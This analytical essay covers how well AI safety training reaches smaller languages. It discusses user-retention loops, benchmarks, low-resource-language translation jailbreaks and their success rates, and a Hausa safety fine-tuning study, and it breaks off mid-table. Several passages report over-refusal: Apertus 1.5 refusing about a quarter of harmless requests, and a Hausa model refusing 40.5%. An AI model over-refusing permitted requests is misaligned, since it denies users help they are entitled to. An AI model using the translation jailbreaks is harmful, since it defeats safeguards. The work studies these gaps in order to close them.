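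The company retrains its system in rounds. From one round to the next, the expected number of users in group k changes according to the rule

λ_k (next round) = λ_k · ν(R_k) + b_k.

Here λ_k is the current number of users, R_k is how badly the system serves them on average, and b_k is the number of newcomers. The function ν gives the fraction of users who stay. In the simplest case it is 1 − R, so a system that fails on 25% of a group's requests loses 25% of the group. The remaining users and the newcomers supply the data for the next round. Standard training minimises the average error over all the data, so a small group has little influence on the result.

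Suppose a chatbot has 8,000 users who write in Mandarin and 2,000 who write in Hakka, and gains 500 new Mandarin users and 200 new Hakka users each round. Suppose also that its failure rate in each language is 5% divided by that language's share of users, and that the same percentage of that language's users leave each round. The chatbot then fails on 6.25% of Mandarin requests and 25% of Hakka requests. After one round, it has 8,000 × 0.9375 + 500 = 8,000 Mandarin users and 2,000 × 0.75 + 200 = 1,700 Hakka users. Hakka's share of users has dropped from 20% to 17.5%, so the failure rate in Hakka rises to 28.5%.

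| Round | Mandarin users | Hakka users | Hakka share | Hakka failure rate | Hakka users if the failure rate stayed at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20.0% | 25.0% | 2,000 |
| 1 | 8,000 | 1,700 | 17.5% | 28.5% | 1,700 |
| 2 | 8,015 | 1,415 | 15.0% | 33.3% | 1,475 |
| 3 | 8,044 | 1,144 | 12.4% | 40.2% | 1,306 |

The Hakka group also shrinks in the last column, where there is no loop, because a service that fails a quarter of the time loses users. After three rounds, the loop accounts for only about 160 of the 856 lost users, but it matters more in later rounds. With a constant failure rate, the group would level off at 800 users. With the loop, it falls by the seventh round to the 200 people who have just joined. A decline in Hakka users is therefore not enough to show a loop unless researchers also show that the failure rate rose because users had left.

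A gap can develop even between groups that start out equal. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations, two groups of the same size began with similarly good service, and chance fluctuations gave one a slight lead. After 500 rounds, almost nobody from the other group was left.

A simpler example of theirs shows why this can happen. A system picks one number for two groups of users, one that wants −1 and one that wants 1. Each user's loss is the squared distance between the system's number and the one they want. The system picks the average of what users want, which is 0 when the groups are the same size. If one group reaches 51% of users, the average moves towards it by 0.02. When the fraction of users who stay is e^(−loss), that group makes up about 51.1% of users in the next round, and its lead keeps growing.

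The result depends on competition between the groups, because a single number can't move towards one group without moving away from the other. A language model has far more capacity to serve both, and Mandarin text might improve its Hakka through cross-lingual transfer. So the loop and transfer positions differ on how much a model's failure rate in a language depends on data in that language.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested retention by having a thousand online workers retype tweets in African-American or Standard American English, using autocomplete systems trained on different mixtures of the two. The workers then said whether they would keep using the system. For African-American English, the median share who would stay was 70% with standard training and 85% with training that limited errors for whichever users the system served worst. A developer might therefore weaken the loop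 without collecting more data. But these are survey answers, and the researchers simulated the later rounds because a live experiment would have cost too much.

### Whether safety failures drive users away

The model works differently if "served badly" means that safety fails. Users leave only over failures they notice and mind, so people who wanted the harmful answer they got would not leave over it. Someone who gets dangerous health advice may leave, but only if they learn that it was dangerous and blame the chatbot. A Hausa speaker who falls ill after using a toxic local product may never connect the illness with the chatbot that called the product safe.

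Failures of this kind are probably also much rarer than ordinary ones. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 2% of requests in Hausa are about health, 10% of the answers to those are dangerous, and a quarter of the people who get a dangerous answer realise it. Users would then notice a safety failure in 0.05% of requests. If the model also misunderstands 25% of requests, and users always notice, they would notice 500 ordinary failures for every safety failure. One dangerous answer could do much more than one clumsy answer to drive someone away, but it would have to do hundreds of times more for safety failures to drive away as many people overall.

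Over-refusal is easier to notice, which is why Lucas and colleagues made it central to their argument. But it would push speakers out of a small language only if models refused harmless requests more often in that language than in English. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found no clear difference in these refusal rates between English and the six African languages tested, though models often refused around half of its harmless requests. Off-target and incoherent replies were more common in the African languages, and those would give people a reason to switch to English.

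The gap between languages can be much larger in comprehension than in over-refusal. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% across four lower-resource languages. Failures that frequent give people reason to stop using a model in their language long before safety becomes an issue.

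*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) extends this kind of model and finds that a policy can keep each group's share of users steady if it equalises the error that makes people leave. If it equalises something else, the shares can diverge even though the policy looks fair. So if Hausa speakers leave because a model misunderstands them, bringing its refusal rate in Hausa up to the English level would do little to keep them.

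Bilingual people can also switch languages without leaving the service, an option that Hashimoto and colleagues' model doesn't include. The company keeps the customer and may not notice a problem, but the smaller language loses a writer. The use loop that Chang describes is still untested, and nobody seems to have measured how safety failures affect language use either. That effect is probably the least supported step in the loop.

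### Fewer users and less feedback

If people do leave, developers get fewer ratings and complaints in that language. This matters for ordinary mistakes, which users have good reason to report, but less for unsafe answers to harmful requests, because the person who asked is unlikely to complain and may even rate the answer highly. Having more Hausa users wouldn't by itself teach a model to refuse harmful requests in Hausa.

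Developers can also produce safety data by translating it from English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that two recent guard models, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, cover 17 and 119 languages, and that multilingual data for such tools relies substantially on machine translation of English safety data. *How I Aligned Your Model* expanded 2,500 English requests into training material in 44 languages. This method is limited by the quality of machine translation, but not by how many people use a chatbot in a language.

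The amount of data may not be the main constraint. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi study in which 40,000 carefully filtered translations of preference data worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. If that holds for smaller languages, developers could make up for some missing feedback by choosing better examples.

The link between low use and weak safety coverage is stronger for local harms. Translated English data won't contain the name of a toxic product sold in northern Nigeria, so developers depend on people there to report it. If those people stop using the model in Hausa, or never start, developers may not hear about the product. Having few users could therefore keep coverage of local harms poor even as the model gets better at refusing weapons requests.

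Safety training in English can hinder safety training in other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* notes that well-aligned models often refuse to translate or rewrite the harmful requests that developers need as training examples. These refusals make a new language harder to cover, but developers can work around them, so the problem needn't grow from one generation of models to the next.

Training a model on more text can even make it less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which fine-tuning an aligned model on a new language weakened its safety training, although the new data was harmless. More text in a language therefore doesn't automatically improve safety coverage, as it would have to if the loop could also run in the language's favour.

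### Missing benchmarks and research attention

A lack of benchmarks could make weak safety coverage reinforce itself even if no users leave, because companies have little reason to fix failures that no test reveals. Lemofouet and colleagues count three benchmarks for African languages and eight for Asian ones, but the shortage is worse than those numbers suggest. One of the African benchmarks, Uhura (2024), mainly tests truthfulness and science questions, and the three together cover only a handful of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages.

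Researchers have built new tests despite the shortage. The other two African benchmarks on the list appeared in 2026, and so did *TukaBench* and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The lack of earlier benchmarks may have encouraged some of this work, since researchers look for gaps they can be first to fill.

Research attention could follow a similar loop, in which each study provides data and methods for more studies of the same languages. Yong and colleagues surveyed nearly 300 publications, counted the safety papers that dealt only with English, and compared them with the rest.

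| Year | English only | Other papers | Difference | Share of other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 14% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 83 | 23% |

The survey correctly describes a growing gap in the number of papers, but other languages' share of papers rose. This is evidence against the idea that attention to English is crowding them out, though it is weak because the 2020 share depends on a single paper. The papers on other languages also include work on large languages such as Chinese, so the smallest languages may have gained very little. More research also doesn't necessarily change what companies do, since only five of the 24 model reports in the survey described any multilingual safety work.

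Existing benchmarks seem to influence which small languages researchers test. MultiJail, public since 2023, has 315 requests in each of ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Several of the 2026 studies reused it, so those three languages now have results for dozens of models, while Tajik has hardly any.

Reusing a benchmark also preserves its mistakes. Zhang, Patel and colleagues had native speakers check 945 of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66. An AI judge rated 45 of the 315 English requests mostly or entirely harmless based on their wording. A model could lose points for sensibly answering one of these requests.

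But an existing benchmark also makes it easier to add a language. *How I Aligned Your Model* built its 60-language test from requests in HarmBench, an English benchmark, and anyone who wants to add a 61st language can start by translating the same requests. Reuse therefore helps languages that a translation system supports much more than it helps others.

### A gap that outsiders can exploit

When people stop using a language such as Komi online, the loss mainly affects its speakers, and a company in California has little reason to reverse it. The company has more reason to fix a safety gap in Zulu, because people who speak no Zulu can exploit it with a translation program. Yong and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 in 2023, argued that poor coverage of low-resource languages had once harmed mainly their speakers but "now poses a risk to all LLMs users". They shared their findings with OpenAI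 before publishing them.

A developer with no commercial interest in Zulu still has a reason to improve refusal in it. That reason grows stronger as the safety gap widens, because a wider gap is more useful to attackers and more embarrassing for the company. No similar incentive counteracts digital language death. The incentive to improve refusal seems to have had some effect. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found that translating single requests into four African languages, including Zulu, was ineffective against commercial models.

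This protection is uneven. Attackers want help with things like weapons and fraud, so their interest gives companies no reason to correct bad advice about local medicines or to stop refusing reasonable questions in Javanese. It also doesn't help languages that no translation program covers, or that a model can't write well enough to be useful. For most of Kornai's still languages, companies would face this pressure only once translation programs and models had improved enough to make an attack possible.

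A company can also respond to pressure to close the safety gap by making its model refuse more requests of every kind. That would satisfy someone worried about attackers, but speakers would get a worse service, and more of them might switch to another language.

### Whether gaps have grown or shrunk

MultiJail provides the best evidence of change over time. Lemofouet and colleagues report that models in the original tests were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a study of national-security requests in American and Korean settings, reran MultiJail on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. It found that the gap had "largely closed", with a difference of no more than 1% for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

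*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) used another set of requests and found a similar pattern. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 4.0% of plain harmful requests in English, 5.5% in Swahili and 8.0% in Bengali. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 6.0%, 6.0% and 1.5%. The gap between English and Bengali was 12 percentage points for GPT-4 in 2023 and four for GPT-4o. The two tests used different requests, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

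These results make a strong loop unlikely in the languages tested, but they don't show that the gap has closed in every language. With 315 requests, an unsafe rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, so a small gap in a single language could easily go undetected. Developers have also had three years to train on MultiJail or on its ten languages.

Results are more mixed for languages outside the benchmark. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, the attack success rate for GPT-4o mini was 18% in English and 41% in Yoruba, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash it was seven percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. Ivanova found very high compliance in Tajik and Bashkir as recently as October 2026, though on a Qwen model from 2024. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues at the AI company Cohere judged in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on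 Global AI Safety* (2025) that a large gap remained for many languages beyond the dominant few.

A gap can also close because a model gets worse in English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that newer models aren't always safer. Across the ten languages, Claude 3 Haiku gave unsafe answers 2.3% of the time and the later Claude Haiku 4.5 4.4%, at the same randomness setting. Among the Gemini models, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, 3.5%, and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash had the highest, 11.8%. Those two rates come from different randomness settings, but the setting changed either model's rate by only about one percentage point. All these rates are averages over the ten languages, so they show that overall safety changed, but not whether the gap did.

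*How I Aligned Your Model* comes closest to a proper series. It gave the same requests to two 8-billion-parameter versions of Apertus, the Swiss open model.

| Test set and measure | September 2025 version | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: attack success, original English | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench: attack success, translated | 10.1% | 1.9% |
| HarmBench: harmless requests refused | 10.2% | 25.1% |
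| WildGuard: attack success, original English | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| WildGuard: attack success, translated | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| WildGuard: harmless requests refused | 12.2% | 29.6% |

Attack success on the translated requests fell by 81% on one set and 73% on the other. The gap between English and the translations shrank from 6.2 to 2.1 points on the WildGuard set, but it grew from 1.6 to 1.9 points on the HarmBench set because English improved too. The gap can therefore grow on some tests even when the model has become much harder to misuse in other languages.

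The newer version of Apertus also refuses more than twice as many harmless requests. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so some of those refusals may be sensible. But mislabeling can't easily explain the increase, since both versions were tested on the same requests. Apertus seems to have gained some of its safety by refusing more requests of all kinds, harmless ones included, which ordinary users are likely to notice and dislike.

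Two versions of one model are not enough to establish a trend. An average can also hide poor results in the languages where a loop is most likely. In Yoruba, for example, version 1.5 still did far worse than its average. For languages with less text than Yoruba, we have no comparable measurements from successive models, so we can't say whether their gaps have grown or shrunk.

### The experiment that would decide it

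A decisive study would test several generations of one model family in languages from each of Kornai's classes. Native speakers would write the requests, and the researchers would keep some of them secret so that developers couldn't train on them. Companies often withdraw old models, so the researchers would need to save every reply and have the same judge regrade them all whenever the judging method changed.

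Researchers testing whether weak safety coverage reinforces itself would have to count refusals, harmful answers and unclear replies separately, for both harmful and harmless requests. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* audited 200 seemingly harmless replies from smaller models in Chinese and Hindi and found that only 40.0% were genuine refusals.

Counting unclear replies as safe could badly distort a trend. Suppose an old model refuses 10 of 100 harmful requests in Khmer, answers 10 and gives unclear replies to 80. Its successor refuses 60, answers 30 and gives unclear replies to 10. The number of harmful answers has tripled, but the refusal rate among clear replies has risen from 50% to 67%. A series that counted only harmful answers would show a growing safety gap, even though the newer model understands Khmer better and refuses harmful requests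 more often.

The series should also include pairs of languages with similar amounts of text, where the developer adds safety training for one between two generations. If the gap shrinks equally in both, transfer is the likely explanation. If it shrinks only in the language that received the training, the developer's decision caused the improvement. A widening gap in the other language would be consistent with a loop but wouldn't prove one, because English and the newly covered language might have improved faster.

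To test whether weak safety coverage reinforces itself, a developer could extend safety training to a randomly chosen half of a group of similar languages. Researchers would then follow both halves for several years and compare how much people write in the languages, how much feedback they give and how many new benchmarks appear. If the model becomes safer in the chosen languages but none of these measures changes, weak safety coverage is not what keeps the languages short of text and tools.

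## Which languages developers choose to cover

Developers already do more safety work in some languages than in others, and they do not choose those languages at random. If their choices determine safety coverage, the languages they test should be the ones in which models reliably refuse harmful requests, and refusals in a language should improve soon after developers add it.

### Seven languages for safety, 42 for ability

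Developers usually publish a system card with a new model to describe the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists languages separately for safety and for ability.

| What Anthropic tested | Languages | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to harmful and harmless requests | 7: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian | One average for all seven |
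| General knowledge | 42, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa | 94.0% correct on average |
| Knowledge tied to Indian culture | 11: English and ten Indian languages | 93.0% correct on average |

At least 35 languages were in the general knowledge test but not in the safety test. Fable 5.1's score in Yoruba could be weak despite its high average, but the model probably knows the language well enough that an untested weakness in refusing harmful requests would matter.

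The safety test covered 16 subject areas. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company places before a conversation), 94.67% of Fable 5.1's replies to harmful requests were harmless. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat service, 99.53% were.

The second figure, 0.47%, limits how much the seven languages could differ. If Anthropic used the same number of requests in each language and every harmful reply came in just one, the harmful rate in that language would be only 7 × 0.47%, or 3.3%. Without the system prompt, the same calculation gives 37.3%, so there could be a serious failure in one language that the average doesn't show. For example, the rate could be 3% in six languages and 19.3% in the seventh.

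Anthropic reports that most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and the earlier Claude Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances. It does not break the difference down by language, although it must know the language of each request.

Anthropic also ran longer conversations in which another model played a user who gradually steered towards something harmful, but it doesn't say which languages it used. This omission is significant because Marx and Dunaiski found that language affected harmful output in long conversations but not in single requests. Anthropic also hires workers through outside platforms to choose between answers and test for weaknesses. It describes their pay and welfare standards but not the languages they work in, so we can't tell how much human feedback each language received.

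The company's later cards seem to follow a similar pattern. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares the model's overall rate of harmless replies with that of Opus 5 and again explains the difference by subject. Fable 5.2 came out in November, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) found no meaningful change in the training section of its card.

### What the seven languages have in common

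The seven languages don't closely match a ranking by number of speakers or amount of web text. The table uses Ethnologue's recent counts of first- and second-language speakers and Common Crawl's page counts.

| Ranking | Top seven languages | How many are in Anthropic's safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Total speakers | English, Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish, Arabic, French, Bengali | 5 |
| Web pages | English, Russian, German, Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, French | 4 |

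Anthropic's safety test includes Korean, which is in neither ranking, but not Spanish, which is in both. It also leaves out Indonesian, which has more speakers and more web text than Korean.

Expected revenue doesn't explain the choice well either. The list omits German, Japanese and Spanish, which are the languages of large, profitable markets. It includes Mandarin and Russian, although Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China or Russia.

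Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose these seven languages. It may have wanted a variety of scripts, since the seven use six different ones, and Spanish, German and Indonesian would each have added another language in the Latin alphabet. It may also have considered which languages capable attackers speak.

The amount of web text is a better guide to which languages are left out altogether. All seven languages on the company's list belong to the top two of the six classes in Joshi and colleagues' scheme, which together hold only a few dozen languages. Developers may therefore rule out languages with little text, then choose among the rest on other grounds. One company's list is weak evidence for a general rule, but it fits a mixture of the loop and decision positions better than either alone.

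### Official support and actual refusal

Developers of open models often publish a list of the languages a model officially supports. Alibaba's 2025 list for Qwen3 has 119 languages and dialects. It includes Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers, and Friulian, a regional language of northeastern Italy, but not Hausa, Yoruba or Amharic, which each have tens of millions of speakers. The number of speakers is therefore a poor guide to official support, and Occhini and colleagues found a similar result when they counted models.

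A rough check on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B suggests that official support for a language does not by itself determine how safe a model is in it. Meta names only eight supported languages for the model: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. In the 60-language test in *How I Aligned Your Model*, results varied among the unlisted languages. Compared with English, attacks on the model succeeded less often in Slovak and Belarusian, but about twice as often in Japanese and Yoruba.

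So this model shows no consistent drop. Slovak and Belarusian may have gained from larger related languages, as the transfer position suggests. A list of supported languages is also a poor record of a developer's decisions, because a company can include a language in training without promising that the model works well in it.

Companies also choose which languages to use for marketing. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra* launch page in Swahili, Malayalam, Filipino, Lithuanian, Croatian and Latvian, which has only about 1.5 million native speakers. In the Latvian version, OpenAI describes Astra as the most intelligent and best-aligned model in the world.

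These translations show that OpenAI wants customers who read Latvian, but not whether it tested the model's refusals in Latvian. OpenAI may not even check the translations equally carefully. The Filipino page gives Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, as 99%, while the other five give 99.9%. In September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and untested languages are among those settings.

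### What governments have tested

Government institutes could fill some of the gaps that companies leave. Their main effort so far is a joint exercise that Singapore's AI safety institute led for an international network of such institutes. The participants tested two open models in English, Cantonese, Mandarin, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Swahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in the nine other languages than in English.

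The participants translated more than 6,000 requests, covering privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Both AI judges and people graded the replies. The exercise was partly a trial of methods, and the participants concluded that translations need adapting to local culture and that human graders need clearer instructions. Because the exercise tested only two models, neither a leading closed one, the results can't show how well the industry covers these ten languages.

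Membership of the network probably influenced the choice of languages. Japanese, Korean, French, Malay and Swahili are all official languages of countries that took part. Kenya was the only African participant, and Swahili was the only language of sub-Saharan Africa in the test. Nigeria and Ethiopia did not take part, and the test did not include Hausa, Yoruba or Amharic. The choice of languages extended coverage to Swahili, which has little web text, but left out others of similar size.

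Singapore also organised a public exercise in late 2024, in which people from nine Asian countries tested four models for cultural bias in English and their own languages. Participants looked for stereotypes, so the results don't show much about whether the models refuse harmful requests.

Individuals have covered some of the languages that institutes haven't reached. Faruna chose four West African languages because Igala was in no major multilingual benchmark and companies were already deploying AI systems in health, legal and government services in Nigeria and nearby countries. The measured refusal rates are unreliable. However, Faruna built the test in Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, and prepared it for the institute's shared collection, so a government tester could run a corrected version without building the test from scratch.

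### What the law requires

Laws on advanced AI have so far focused more on requiring companies to be open about their testing than on specifying which languages to test. Anthropic says it follows California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The California law requires a developer to publish certain facts about each new frontier model, including the languages it supports, but it doesn't require a safety test in each language. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 describes Claude as multilingual and adds that "Output quality varies by language", but the passage names no languages, so a reader can't learn from it whether Claude supports Amharic.

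The European code requires companies to assess and reduce severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, but does not list languages in which they must do so. A company might reasonably decide that a serious assessment has to include other languages, since an attacker can use any of them, but the code leaves that judgement to the company and its regulator. Kanepajs and colleagues' proposal for mandatory multilingual assessments would go further than either set of rules.

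European law is more specific about social media. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many human moderators they have for each official EU language. In its first report, in 2023, X (formerly Twitter) listed 2,294 moderators for English, 81 for German and one each for Croatian, Dutch, Latvian and Polish. In May 2024 the European Commission demanded more information after a later report showed that X had cut its moderation staff by almost 20% and its coverage from 11 EU languages to seven.

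The rule did not stop X from dropping four languages, but it allowed the regulator to notice within months. If AI companies had to publish safety results by language, a decline in one language would be visible even when the average barely changed. But publishing these results would also show attackers which language is weakest. To avoid this, a regulator could receive the detailed figures in private or delay publication until the company has fixed the problem.

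### Burmese and the languages of Ethiopia

Social media companies made similar choices about language a decade earlier. During the 2010s, Facebook became the main way people in Myanmar used the internet. Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015. People were already using the site then to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In August 2017, the army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

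Facebook expanded its team of Burmese-speaking reviewers after the violence in Myanmar. In March 2018, the head of a United Nations investigation said social media had played a determining role there, and American senators questioned Facebook's chief executive about it the following month. Facebook had about 60 Burmese-speaking reviewers by that June and 99 by November. It also admitted it had not done enough. Myanmar already had about 18 million Facebook users, so a lack of users can't explain the earlier neglect.

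Burmese also had an encoding problem. Most phones in Myanmar used a font called Zawgyi, which assigns Burmese letters to different computer codes than the Unicode standard does, so software built for Unicode misread much of what people wrote. Facebook built a converter, and Myanmar officially moved to Unicode in October 2019. Money and attention could get reviewers hired within months, but the software had to wait for a fix to an encoding problem that had lasted for years.

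According to internal documents that Reuters described in 2021, Facebook had no software in 2020 for detecting misinformation in Burmese, two years after promising to do better in Myanmar. It also had none for detecting hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, Ethiopia's two largest languages. War broke out in the Ethiopian region of Tigray in November 2020. A year later, Facebook's parent company, Meta, said it could review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, four of the more than 80 languages spoken in Ethiopia.

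The campaign group Global Witness later tested whether these improvements worked. In March 2022, it submitted eight advertisements in Burmese that called for violence against the Rohingya, and that June it did the same with 12 advertisements in Amharic. Facebook approved all 20, and Global Witness withdrew them before anyone could see them. The results suggest that Facebook's screening of advertisements was hardly working in either language, but the tests were small and covered only advertisements, so they don't show that reviewers were missing every hateful post.

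The moderation arrangements were also fragile. In early 2023, Sama, a Nairobi contractor whose staff reviewed posts from Ethiopia and other African countries for Meta, stopped doing moderation work, and Meta switched to another firm.

This history gives the decision position considerable support. Coverage in Burmese grew quickly once Facebook chose to pay for it, before the language had gained many more writers or much more text. But the pressure came from atrocities, a United Nations inquiry and foreign journalists, and few languages will ever attract that much attention. Facebook also didn't apply the lesson in Ethiopia in time.

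A company has to pay moderators every month, but a language model keeps the refusals it has learned for as long as the company offers the model. The company has to repeat the training for each new model, however, and could drop a language then without dismissing anyone. Unless it publishes results by language, outsiders would find out only by testing the new model.

### When a community keeps its data

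To cover some languages, a developer needs the agreement of the people who speak them, and they may refuse. The view that coverage depends only on the developer's decision does not account for these cases.

The best-known case is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it asked people to read sentences aloud in Māori, and about 2,500 of them recorded some 310 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recogniser. When Lionbridge, an American company that gathers language data, wanted to buy Māori recordings, Te Hiku turned it down.

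Schools in New Zealand once punished children for speaking Māori, and volunteers later did much of the work of reviving it. Te Hiku reasons that if a foreign company obtains their recordings, it can build a product and sell it back to them, while the profits and the decisions about how the language is used go abroad. Te Hiku therefore regards itself as a guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and its licence allows others to use them only for purposes that benefit Māori. This approach follows the principle of data sovereignty, which holds that a community should control the data that comes from it.

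*Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026) reviews projects in Māori, Irish, Guaraní and Inuktitut, including government projects and partnerships with large technology companies. It also argues that real community control is vital both for ethical AI and for reviving a language.

A refusal doesn't always keep a language out of a model. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Its software had labelled 1,381 of those hours as Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku had collected. The true amount may be lower, since OpenAI found that much of the audio labelled as Welsh was in English. Te Hiku objected that OpenAI had used Māori speech without asking the people it came from.

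A company can make its model better at a language while the community that speaks it withholds the material that would make the model safer in that language. The missing material would matter most for local harms, which translated English examples don't cover. People who know the local slurs, remedies and disputes have good reason to ask who will see a list of them.

It is also unclear who may refuse on behalf of a language. Te Hiku has strong local roots but doesn't represent every Māori speaker, and some may prefer a safer chatbot to tighter control over recordings. A large language such as Hausa has no single body that could plausibly give or withhold consent for all its speakers. In such cases, developers will probably negotiate with whichever group will work with them.

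One possible compromise is to publish data on terms negotiated with the speakers who help produce it. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes a test of AI replies to refugees and asylum seekers in English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. Native speakers from Respond Crisis Translation, a network of volunteer and professional translators, scored 120 pairs of scenarios on six criteria based on human rights. They found unsafe referrals, missing warnings and stereotyped assumptions. The organisers then published the data openly, on terms they had agreed with the evaluators.

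Pakzad and a colleague at Mozilla.ai then turned the failures into written policies for guard models, in English and Farsi. The guard models sometimes scored the same reply differently depending on the policy's language. The next round of tests will pair English with Farsi and with Spanish. The Kurdish and Pashto speakers had agreed to share their judgements, but neither language has its own policy yet.

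## What it takes to extend safety training to one language

Kornai thought that a language needed an agreed spelling, years of schooling for its speakers and trained computational linguists before it could be used digitally. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests in one language seems to take much less. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* tried this for Hausa in October 2026, using 10,000 translated examples and two graphics processors.

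Hausa was one of Kornai's clear examples of a vital language, so it already had most of what he thought necessary. Google Translate could produce the examples, educated speakers could correct them, and the model's pre-training data included some Hausa.

### Gold and silver examples

The researchers started from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English collection of about 70,000 requests, each with two replies labelled for safety and type of harm. They dropped four types of harm they considered irrelevant to Hausa speakers: copyright, privacy violations, white-collar crime and animal abuse. That choice is debatable. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a safety dataset for ten African languages including Hausa, kept a privacy category, partly on the basis of a policy paper about African priorities in AI safety.

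Google Translate turned 10,000 of the requests and their replies into Hausa. People then edited 3,000 of these, the "gold" examples, in four passes. They corrected the grammar, checked the meaning, adjusted the level of formality and replaced Western organisations and settings with local ones. The other 7,000, the "silver" examples, were left unedited.

Checking that translations keep their meaning matters most for safety. Machine translation tends to soften harmful language, so a harmful English reply can become harmless in Hausa. The model then has no bad example to learn from.

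The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in up to two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the better reply to each request. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from both replies, without the separate reward model that reinforcement learning needs. For each pair, the training program calculates

m = β · [log(P_new(better) / P_old(better)) − log(P_new(worse) / P_old(worse))]

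and adjusts the model to reduce the loss, −log(1 / (1 + e^−m)). P_old is a reply's probability before this stage, P_new is its current probability, and β is a constant that the developers choose.

The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two replies change relative to each other. If β is 1 and the better reply becomes half as probable as before while the worse one becomes a tenth as probable, then m is log 5, or about 1.6, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18. This counts as progress in training, although the model has become less likely to write the better reply and may be producing gibberish instead.

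### What the training changed

The researchers tested the original model and four trained versions on 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests written by native speakers. Google's Gemini judged the replies. The scores for quality and helpfulness give half credit to a middling reply.

| Version | Harmful requests: safe replies | Harmful requests: quality of the Hausa | Harmless requests: refused | Harmless requests: helpfulness |
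|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 25.6% |
| Fine-tuned on gold | 100% | 23.8% | 40.5% | 18.0% |
| Fine-tuned on gold and silver | 100% | 35.0% | 24.5% | 26.0% |
| Gold, then DPO | 100% | 2.3% | 11.0% | 25.5% |
| Gold and silver, then DPO | 100% | 3.6% | 11.0% | 23.5% |

The study calls the column of 100% scores a refusal rate, but Gemini judged only whether each reply was safe, and gibberish counts as safe. By this count, no version gave a harmful reply, but that may be too generous. In one published example, about stealing candles from a shop, the version fine-tuned on gold and silver data refused and then suggested workarounds.

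After fine-tuning on gold examples, the model wrote recognisable refusals but also refused 40.5% of harmless requests. Adding the silver examples cut over-refusal to 24.5% and improved the model's Hausa, so unedited machine translation can be worth using. The researchers didn't train a version on silver examples alone, so we can't tell whether the editing was worth the effort.

The silver examples made little difference to DPO. According to the study, each silver pair consisted of two safe replies of different quality, so the pairs taught the model little about how to tell safe replies from unsafe ones.

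### Refusing in good Hausa

The researchers conclude that current methods teach models "when to refuse more readily than how to do so fluently". On this view, the boundary between safe and unsafe requests transfers from English fairly easily, but a model must know Hausa well to explain a refusal in it. Their main evidence is that DPO reduced over-refusal to 11% while the quality of the Hausa fell sharply.

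A simpler explanation is that DPO largely undid the fine-tuning. Both DPO versions scored close to the original model on every measure in the table. In the published examples, neither version refuses a harmful request, and one reply nearly repeats the original model's words. When the researchers asked what *dahu* is (a Hausa food made from millet), the original model and both DPO versions answered in Chinese. A model that hardly refuses anything will also refuse few harmless requests, so the 11% is poor evidence that the model had learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

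Azime and colleagues give better evidence for the same conclusion. They gave ten models requests in ten African languages, along with their English versions, and had GPT-5.6 Sol score the replies for safety and for language. The table shows average scores out of 100 for four of the models.

| Model | Safety: African languages | Safety: English | Language: African languages | Language: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
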